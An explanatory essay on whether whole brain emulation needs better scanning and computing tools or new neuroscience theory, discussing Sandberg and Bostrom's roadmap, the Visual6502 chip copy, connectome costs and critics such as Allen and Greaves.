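# Does whole brain emulation need better neuroscience tools or new theory?

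## What whole brain emulation is, and what kinds of knowledge it calls for

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave essentially as the original would. Nobody has done this for any animal, though rough models of worm, fish and fly brains exist.

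Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop with neuroscientists and specialists in scanning and computing. They thought that further development of existing technology might be enough to achieve emulation, whereas nobody had a clear idea of how far off artificial intelligence was. Other researchers think that discoveries about how brains work have to come first. Judging between these views requires knowing what an emulation would be and what building one would involve.

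A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called an axon. The spike reaches other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, the first neuron releases a chemical into a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres, and the chemical makes the second neuron more or less likely to spike. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, act more slowly and widely and change how neurons respond to their inputs. Dopamine and serotonin are examples.

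A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first in 1986, covering the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, didn't come out until 2024. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion.

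### From tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, scan interpretation and simulation. For the scan, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the images have to resolve about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. A scan of a human brain would contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, if each measured 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

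Scan interpretation turns those images into the numbers and rules that a model needs. Software aligns the slices, follows each cell's outline from one slice to the next, finds the synapses and sorts the neurons into types. In 2008 people did much of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre of tissue. AI-based tracing software has since reduced this manual work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. Tracing gives only a neuron's shape, but the model also needs parameters, such as the strength of each synapse or the voltage at which a neuron fires. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in scan interpretation.

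In the simulation step, a computer runs the model forward in small increments of time. At each increment, it applies component models, which are rules for how one part, such as a neuron or a synapse, changes state in response to its inputs. One of the simplest is the "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up incoming spikes, each weighted by the strength of its synapse. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. The model also needs a simulated body, and probably an environment for it to act in.

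Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, though with nothing like its actual wiring. Schons describes one by the mathematician Jianfeng Feng and his team at Fudan University, who simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors and needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. An MRI scan of Feng's own brain guided the density of neurons and their connections, but MRI cannot resolve single neurons or synapses.

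Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) divide the work slightly differently, into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and modelling it. The 2008 scheme had no separate step for recording from the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues would use these recordings to set parameters that the wiring doesn't determine and to check the finished model.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates a Commodore 64 recreates that machine's instruction set and timing, so the old software runs unmodified. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal process that causes those results, at some suitable level of description.

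They also give a formal version. Let the state of a system at time *t* be *x(t)*, let *I* be its input and *O* its output, and write

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*,  *O(t) = g(x(t))*.

Here *f* is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and *g* is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A model has its own states *X*, rule of change *F* and output rule *G*. The model simulates the system if, given the same inputs and a close enough starting state, its outputs match the system's within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states.

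If the simulation test is applied strictly, no model of a brain could pass even that test for long. A circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences between two copies grow until the copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

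Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. More text would improve the imitation, but the model would still be trained to match the text.

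AI built from scratch, or de novo AI, is machine intelligence that people design or train without copying a particular brain. Large language models are an example, since their training starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the model predicts text well.

Lifelike behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the Carboncopies Foundation objected that the walking and grooming were routines in the body's software, which the brain model only switched on. It argued that such a body could look like a fly even when fed a random signal.

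### Levels of detail and degrees of success

An emulation copies internal workings only down to some depth. The Commodore program copies what the processor does with its stored bits, but not the currents inside the chips. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of depth, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds something to the one before it.

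| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, joined by a wiring plan common to the species |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
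| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and the effects of modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites in parts of each cell |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
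| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The choice of level affects how much theory the project needs. Near the top of the table, a modeller needs little data or computing power but has to understand what brain regions compute, which is likely to be very complicated. Near the bottom, the basic mechanics are well understood, but the modeller needs enormous quantities of simple data and a computer that may never exist. Most participants at the 2007 workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough.

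Sandberg and Bostrom grade success on a separate scale. A parts list and a complete scan, combined into a brain database, are milestones but not yet emulation. A *functional* emulation produces the right general kind of activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A *species-generic* emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An *individual* emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills, so that someone who knew the animal could recognise it.

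Three further criteria rank above these. An emulation might fill a *social role*, such as doing a person's job or, at the extreme, passing for that person among acquaintances. It might have a *mind*, meaning conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had. And it might preserve *personal identity*, so that it would be correct to call it the same person, or at least a continuation of them. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these three aside and say it is not obvious how far meeting the lower criteria would bring them about.

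The Carboncopies Foundation wrote in 2026 that researchers still had no agreed list of success criteria for whole brain emulation, though it thought any such list would almost certainly have to cover a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. Schons's working minimum for a "biologically faithful" emulation includes a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He says no existing model meets that standard.

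### What "needing theory" can mean

People who argue over whether whole brain emulation needs new theory can have quite different kinds of knowledge in mind. Instruments and computing power, such as microscopes, slicing machines, storage and processors, are the furthest from theory. The other extreme is a whole-system theory, which would explain how the brain's parts together produce perception, memory, thought or consciousness. Models of individual components, such as synapses, and the rules for deriving those models from a scan fall between the two.

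An electron microscope can show that a synapse exists. The synapse appears as a cluster of tiny sacs of transmitter next to a dense patch of membrane, with another dense patch across the gap. Finding every synapse in a large brain is a huge job that calls for better microscopes and image recognition.

A synapse's strength is harder to measure. Normally an experimenter triggers a spike in the first neuron and measures the response in the second, which is impossible in dead, preserved tissue. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether anyone could infer strength from a synapse's appearance. As a reason for doubt, they noted that "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor needed for normal transmission, look the same as active ones in micrographs.

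Holler and colleagues later found a partial answer in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). They recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons, a common type of excitatory cell, in slices of mouse cortex. They then used an electron microscope to image all the apparent contacts between the same cells. A synapse's strength rose in proportion to its size, so researchers can now estimate its strength by measuring it in a scan of such tissue.

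The image shows the size of the synapse, but researchers had to experiment on living cells to learn what that size implies, so a sharper microscope alone would not have produced that rule. The rule is not a theory of the cortex either, since a researcher could apply it without knowing what the two neurons contribute to the mouse's sense of touch.

The rule also covers only a small part of what a modeller needs. It comes from one kind of connection in one region of one species, and Schons considers it unclear how well such findings carry over to others. Connectome modellers often use the number of contacts between two neurons as a stand-in for strength, but *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* warns that two connections with the same count could still differ in strength. Synapses also weaken or strengthen with repeated use, so the model needs a rule for that change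 as well. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a simple weight would be too crude, and that a handful of changing quantities per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe.

Someone who knew all of this about every synapse might still not know what the circuit is for. *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) starts from the connectome of the whole fly brain and still has to infer a function for each cell type. It calculates how strongly the sense organs, and cells with known functions, excite or inhibit each cell type through chains of connections. A large language model then proposes a role based on these calculations and published descriptions of the known cells. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation could run without anyone knowing these functions, although they grant that some understanding of function helps in deciding what to measure and in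 testing the result.

Much of the dispute about emulation concerns component models and the rules for deriving them from a scan. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether emulation needs better tools or new science, depending on whether they count the link between a synapse's size and its strength as measurement or as a discovery about the brain. In practice, the distinction matters for funding. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra money to scale up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to help less where the obstacle was a lack of neuroscientific understanding.

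Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article that quotes two of the same researchers, is optimistic about emulating small animals within years. But it notes that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to work out what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

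## The view that emulation needs better instruments, not a new theory of the mind

Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis was that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. Emulation would require a database of the relevant low-level facts about that brain, and knowledge of the local rules by which its parts change from one moment to the next. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is different from knowing why it is organised that way. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scientists could learn everything about the brain's parts and their interactions and still have no idea how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

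They called this assumption "non-organicism". Sandberg repeated it in a 2013 chapter, *Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*. According to the chapter, as quoted in Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022), the assumption is characteristic of the emulation approach to AI, which calls for understanding only "the component parts and their functional interactions". Bostrom put the point more strongly in *Superintelligence* (2014): "No fundamental conceptual or theoretical breakthrough is needed for whole brain emulation to succeed." He expected scanning, scan interpretation and simulation to require a great deal of technical progress, all of it incremental.

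The view appeals partly because a full understanding of the brain looks very distant. Mandelbaum, a philosopher who is sceptical of emulation, notes that under Sandberg's forecasting model, emulation had a 50% chance of arriving by 2064, and that even an optimist would see almost no chance of fully understanding the brain by then. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the 2007 workshop, expects emulations to arrive by the same route, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which they do most of the work. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, acknowledged that a brain model has to span many scales of size and time, but saw no fundamental obstacle to building one that behaves just like the original.

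### The argument in steps

1. A brain's behaviour arises from what its parts do. Each part changes state according to its own current state and the signals that reach it.
2. Suppose a database records every relevant part of one brain, with its properties, state and connections, and suppose researchers know the update rule for each kind of part. The database and the rules then determine what the brain will do next, apart from random noise.
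3. A computer that applies the rules to the database over and over will therefore produce the behaviour of the whole, including patterns that nobody put in deliberately.
4. Researchers can build the database and find the rules without knowing what any circuit is for. Emulation therefore doesn't have to wait for a theory of the mind.

In the formal definition of emulation given earlier, a single rule *f* took the whole brain from one state to the next. The argument treats *f* as a large collection of small rules. If *xᵢ* is the state of part *i*, then

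*xᵢ(t+1) = fₖ(xᵢ(t), uᵢ(t), θᵢ)*,

where *k* is the type of part (a particular kind of neuron, say), *uᵢ* stands for the signals arriving from other parts, and *θᵢ* for the part's own parameters. The scan has to supply the type, connections and parameters of every part, which for a human brain means billions of neurons and far more synapses. Experiments on living cells have to supply *fₖ*, but only once for each type. The equation has no term for what a part contributes to seeing or remembering.

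Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of "binding", the brain's ability to combine features such as colour and shape so that we perceive one object. Some neuroscientists think binding depends on groups of neurons oscillating in synchrony. If they are right, and the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model of those neurons and connections will oscillate too. The modellers wouldn't have to program the oscillations, or even know that binding depended on them.

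Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which a computer simulates every elementary particle in a brain using the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Its builders could rely on known physics and would need no biological model. He calls this case unrealistic because no one could collect the data or build the computer. He thinks a plausible emulation would represent individual neurons and their connections, some of each neuron's branching structure, and perhaps a few changing quantities per synapse. It would track transmitter concentrations but not individual transmitter molecules.

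Bostrom also sets a fairly low standard for success. The emulation only has to preserve enough of the brain's function to do intellectual work, and he expects much of the biological detail to be irrelevant to that.

### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom list six scientific assumptions behind their approach. They explain what would follow if scale separation failed, but do not do so for the other five. The table's consequences for those five are inferences from each assumption's role in the argument.

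| Assumption | What it means | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer with enough time and memory could calculate the brain's activity, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour | No program could reproduce the brain's behaviour, however good the scan |
| Non-organicism | It is enough to understand the parts and their interactions | Researchers would need a theory of the whole before they could build a working model |
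| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer details stop mattering | Emulation would be infeasible, though models of particular processes could still be useful |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | Nobody could run the finished scan, except perhaps at a finer level where the parts are better understood |
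| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could really build can run the model | Emulation would be possible only in principle, unless theory supplied a simpler model |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body | The scan and the model would have to cover much more of the body |

Some of these failures would matter more than others. If brain-centredness were false, emulation would be a larger project of the same kind. Mandelbaum considers the body a small obstacle, since anyone able to copy a whole brain should find it much easier to supply artificial senses, limbs and surroundings. If computability were false, no digital emulation could succeed, but Sandberg and Bostrom think attempts would reveal this through large discrepancies between model and brain.

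Non-organicism could also fail, less obviously, if a neuron's behaviour depends too heavily on the rest of the brain. Researchers usually study neurons in a slice of tissue or in an animal performing a narrow task, but the same neuron might follow a different rule in an intact brain, where other cells and neuromodulators act on it. If only a few outside influences matter, modellers can add them as extra inputs. If there are many, and they depend on what the rest of the brain is doing, modellers may need to know a good deal about the whole brain before they can find the rule for the neuron.

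The hardest requirement is that scale separation, component tractability and simulation tractability all hold at the same level of detail. No computer could run a model at the finest levels, and nobody knows the rules for a model at the coarsest. The view therefore depends on a level in between, such as one of the 2007 workshop's levels 4 to 6, where researchers can safely ignore finer detail, understand the components and run the simulation. Someone can accept that brains are physical and computable and still doubt that such a level exists.

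Bostrom describes this as a trade-off between insight and technology. With better instruments, modellers can copy more detail and need to understand less of it. Better tools and new theory are therefore partial substitutes, and how much theory emulation needs depends on how good the tools become.

The six assumptions don't cover whether an emulation would be conscious. For that, Sandberg and Bostrom also need "multiple realizability", the idea that different physical materials can support the same mental states. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, a leading advocate of emulation, accepted it in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), comparing it to moving a program from one type of computer to another.

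### How much understanding the view still requires

Sandberg and Bostrom, who are proponents of this view, accept that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers need that understanding to choose what to measure and to check their models. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a successful project to involve a broad understanding of many low-level processes but to fall far short of a full understanding of the mind. They also expect this knowledge to build up as researchers collect data, try limited emulations, find out what is missing and improve their instruments.

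Bostrom says less about this in 2014, but he does call for a "great expansion" of the library of neuron models. He also describes how the project might stall if researchers had plenty of scans and fast computers but couldn't get the neuron models to work. The emulation would then behave like a brain having a seizure until someone fixed the last error, when it might suddenly become coherent. Even a well-informed observer might not know beforehand how many errors remained.

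This possibility is in tension with his claim that no breakthrough is needed. He regards neuron models as one more technology to improve, partly because reasonable models of many types of neuron already existed. Yet in the same chapter he notes that nobody knew how strong the worm's synapses were, or which ones excite and which inhibit. Mandelbaum observes in a footnote that the no-breakthrough claim assumes neuroscientists can make sense of a connectome without new concepts.

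*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats finding the rules by which neurons compute as a separate challenge from scanning, and calls it "functionalization". Whether functionalization is a problem of instruments rather than theory depends on how many rules there are and whether ordinary laboratory experiments can find them.

### A microchip copied from photographs

The Visual6502 project has carried out the whole procedure on a computer chip. Programmers usually write emulators, such as the Commodore 64 emulator mentioned earlier, from a processor's documentation. The Visual6502 team instead copied the chip's physical circuit, much as researchers hope to copy a brain's neurons and synapses. The team calls its program a "simulation" and the ordinary kind an "emulation", but in the terms used here, its program is an emulation at the level of transistors.

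The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975 and used in the Apple II and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari 2600 games console. The 6502's designers laid it out by hand, and their paper drawings no longer exist, according to the programmer Russ Cox in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Many programmers knew the chip's instructions, but according to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, almost nobody apart from the designers understood how the physical circuit carried them out.

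James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they made the copy. They exposed the chip and photographed its surface through a microscope, then stripped it down to its lowest layer, the silicon substrate, and photographed that too. They assembled the photographs into two aligned images and traced the outline of every wire, contact and region of silicon, more than 20,000 components in all.

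A few fixed rules determine how these components connect where they touch or cross. Software applied the rules to the outlines and produced a list of 3,510 transistors and the connections between them, which is the chip's connectome. The component model was very simple because a transistor in this chip acts as a switch: the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. The team gave the list to a general-purpose transistor simulator and ran the simulation.

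The copy worked as soon as the tracing was finished. James and colleagues made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them all while tracing. Greg James did the imaging and tracing in about six weeks of his spare time, although the simulation software took many months. Visual6502 reports that the team spent about two months trying to automate the tracing but gave up because correcting the software's mistakes took longer than drawing the outlines by hand. People who map brains have had similar trouble with automated tracing.

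The team also copied the Atari's graphics chip in this way. For a third chip, a simple memory and timer, they wrote an ordinary emulator based on its known function. With all three chips, the program ran Atari games, though slowly. One version of the simulated processor ran at about 27 clock cycles per second, compared with roughly a million in the original.

Copying the circuit also captured behaviour missing from the documentation. The 6502 responds to some "illegal" instruction codes that its designers never officially defined, and someone writing an emulator from the manual could easily miss them. CCC's *Reverse Engineering MOS 6502*, a summary of a talk on the project, lists these codes among the things the copied circuit helped to explain. One contributor wrote in the forum thread *6502 simulated mind uploading for microprocessors* that other models came from understanding the processor,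 whereas "we only had to understand how transistors work".

Even so, the team had to decide which properties of a transistor mattered. Real transistors take time to switch, leak current and store charge. The simulated ones do none of these things, and the program still runs. But the team couldn't ignore stored charge. When two parts of the circuit that are cut off from the power supply become connected, their stored charge affects the resulting voltage. Visual6502 handles this with a crude rule that the part with more components sets the voltage. The rule isn't physically correct, but it is good enough. Somebody had to know enough about transistors to see that this one effect needed a substitute.

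### The same chip under neuroscience's methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the copied chip to test how well neuroscience's methods reveal what a system is doing. They treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a large brain. They also knew how a processor works, so they could check what the methods found. A processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps by adding two stored numbers, and moves on to the next one.

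They began by disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Communications of the ACM reported that about 200 more stopped two of the games and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor that stopped only one game belongs to a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers, which that game used and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found such a result in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors".

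Jonas and Kording then looked at how often each transistor switched on, as a neuroscientist would count a neuron's spikes. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about it.

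Some of the methods produced correct findings. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the processor is working on, influence the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording didn't think this came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

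Their test had limits. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the start-up phase, which uses a narrow range of what the chip can do. They also deliberately used standard methods in a simple way, and thought experiments that isolated one operation, such as repeated addition, might have revealed more. These methods could fail on a chip and still work on brains, but a chip with a few thousand identical parts and complete data ought to be easier to understand than a brain.

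### What the chip does and doesn't establish

The two projects strongly support one part of the instruments view, that copying a system doesn't require understanding it. People used a circuit diagram and a rule for transistors to copy the chip well enough to run its software. Standard analyses of the same copy failed to recover how it worked, even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording call the chip's connectome the "first crucial step" towards simulating it, even though they doubt that a connectome would let anyone understand a brain.

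The Marginal Revolution economics blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) describes the chip project as the same idea that Hanson expects people to use to emulate human brains. The chip was much easier in one respect, though, because everyone already knew what a transistor does. A transistor has three terminals and follows a fixed rule, and the 6502 chip has only one physical type. If the team hadn't known the rule, they could have found it by testing a single transistor on a bench.

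A brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and a typical neuron has at least thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Neurons also behave partly at random. Jonas and Kording point out that researchers can't yet reconstruct each neuron's input-output rule, which depends on its transmitters, its ion channels and the electrical properties of its synapses. The Visual6502 team could take the rule for transistors for granted, but working out the rules for a brain's neurons would be a large research programme. We can't tell from the chip whether that programme would consist of routine measurement or require new ideas.

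In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski points out another difference between chips and brains. A chip's software is separate from its hardware, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", and the connections change with learning. He meant this as a criticism of Jonas and Kording's comparison, but it also matters for copying a brain. The Visual6502 team photographed a chip with the power off and later loaded a game into the simulation, so they didn't have to recover anything the chip had been doing or storing. A brain's memories are stored at least partly in the strengths of its synapses, so a scan has to capture those as well as the circuit diagram.

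### What brain mapping costs now

The instruments view implies that money and engineering should bring steady progress in scanning, and so far they have. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen by a factor of 165, from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different animals and the worm's is an estimate. The zebrafish brain is also much larger than the worm's nervous system, whose 302 neurons come to about $5 million at $16,500 each. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have since completed several adult fruit fly connectomes and imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses. For the zebrafish, software has finished the first round of tracing and people are correcting its errors.

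This correction, known as proofreading, accounts for most of the expected cost of mapping a mammal's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200–300 million, take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total, and the whole project could take 17 years.

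Asimov Press now describes a way to produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, compared with $100 to $300 for Wellcome's total, which is close to what the zebrafish projects spend. This forecast depends on costs falling roughly seventyfold from the level of the zebrafish projects, even though the animal's neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's. At $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

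Asimov Press bases the forecast on three recent techniques. One is expansion microscopy, in which researchers infuse tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twenty times in each direction. An axon 50 nanometres wide then becomes about a micrometre wide, which is wide enough for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Light microscopes are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, so the technique mainly reduces the cost of imaging.

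The other two techniques are meant to help with proofreading. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes", which give each neuron its own combination of proteins. Coloured antibodies stick to these proteins, so different neurons show up in different colours. If the tracing software loses an axon and picks it up again further on, the matching colours show that the two pieces belong to the same cell.

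Google Research's PATHFINDER uses AI to do much of the tracing and correction. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, roughly 100,000 times the speed of hand tracing in 2008. At that rate, one cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours. A mouse brain has a volume of several hundred cubic millimetres, so a mouse project would have to do much of this work in parallel.

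Computing has improved as well. Zanichelli and colleagues say that one graphics processor can now simulate a network the size of an insect's nervous system. Memory and the speed at which processors exchange data now limit models of mammal brains more than raw processing power does.

Progress has been slower on the information that a map of connections leaves out. Electron microscopy shows little about which transmitters a neuron releases, which receptors its synapses have or how its ion channels are distributed, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that most existing connectomes lack this information. Expansion microscopy can help because researchers can label particular molecules and see them in the same images as the wiring. The labels could show which receptors a synapse contains, but researchers would need experiments on living cells to interpret that information, as they would for synapse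 size.

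## The view that discoveries about the brain must come first

Many neuroscientists doubt that better scanners and faster computers could produce an emulation while so much about the brain remains unknown, but their reasons differ. Some expect progress to slow as research uncovers more complexity. Others think researchers can't choose what to scan for until they have a theory of what matters, or point to chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. A few hold that no computer could do what a brain does, in which case no discovery about the brain would make emulation possible.

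### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded the Allen Institute, published *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. The article responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity", a point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, by 2045. He based this on the exponential growth of computing. Allen and Greaves argued that the machines would also need software, that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially.

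Allen and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In their central passage, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that as scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but in a brain, they wrote, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, so a closer look reveals more variation. Kling thinks research on cancer and macroeconomics slows down in the same way. *Existential risk from AI* quotes another passage, in which Allen and Greaves wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

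Allen and Greaves's argument requires less knowledge for emulation than it first appears to. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by a group that studies the future of AI, separates three routes to the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of them likely to succeed by 2045. For duplication, the missing knowledge is a set of models of how the brain's components behave. They demanded a theory of cognition for writing the software, but AI developers have since built highly capable systems without one.

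Their bird analogy blurs this difference. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, they wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller must also know "how everything functions together". Robin Hanson answered that a detailed enough emulation of a bird's moving body would fly. Engineers built aeroplanes instead because, a century ago, they could work out the principles of flight far more easily than they could copy a bird. The diagram is incomplete because it omits the stiffness of the feathers and the force of the muscles, but these are facts about parts that someone could measure without a theory of flight.

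Kurzweil's main argument in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), his reply to Allen, concerned the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would leave about 50 megabytes, perhaps half of which describes the brain. That is far too little to specify trillions of synapses one by one, so he concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated designs, with learning filling in the details.

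In the earlier equation for a single part of the brain, the genome limits how complicated the rules *fₖ* can be. An emulation of a particular person also needs the parameters *θᵢ*, which the genome doesn't limit in this way because experience sets many of them. A small genome also doesn't guarantee that the rules will be easy to find. The biologist PZ Myers (2015), in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, points out that biologists can read a genome cheaply but are far from explaining in detail how it produces a cell.

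Another reply, by the writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), took the instruments view. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* argued that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand, and that scans were improving exponentially. Allen and Greaves had objected that a scan would have to capture the brain's function as well as its structure. Cannon saw no reason why a scan couldn't do both, and cited advances in functional MRI. This was a poor example because, like ordinary MRI, functional MRI can't resolve single neurons.

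AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves had not given enough support for their claim about pace to be judged. Judging it would require a good measure of progress in brain science, and there still isn't one. The 165-fold fall in the cost of reconstructing a neuron is progress in mapping, but Allen and Greaves were worried about understanding. Neuroscientists at the institute Allen founded still stress the brain's complexity. One of them, Christof Koch, describes it in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) as the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe. Yet the institute's article of May 2026 was optimistic about emulating small animals within years. Enough measurement could overcome even extreme complexity, so Koch's description doesn't by itself support the brake.

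### Choosing what to measure

In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent were more concerned with what researchers collect than with how fast they progress. The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European programme with a planned budget of €1 billion. The neurobiologist Henry Markram had promoted it as a new path to understanding the brain, and it grew partly out of his earlier attempt to simulate a block of rat cortex. Within a year of its launch, more than 750 people had signed an open letter of protest to the European Commission. In a later commentary, NeuroPSI's *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?*, Yves Frégnac recalls that he took part in the project's first phase after almost 15 years as biology coordinator of European projects that joined neuroscience to computing.

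Many of the complaints were about management. The project's board had cut back experimental work and planned to dissolve its cognitive neuroscience programme, and all 18 of that programme's principal investigators resigned. But Frégnac and Laurent also argued on scientific grounds that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed connectome to guide its models and no common format for data that laboratories had collected under different conditions. Above all, nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They thought that filling a database without going back and forth between hypothesis and experiment was "at best, a waste of time and money".

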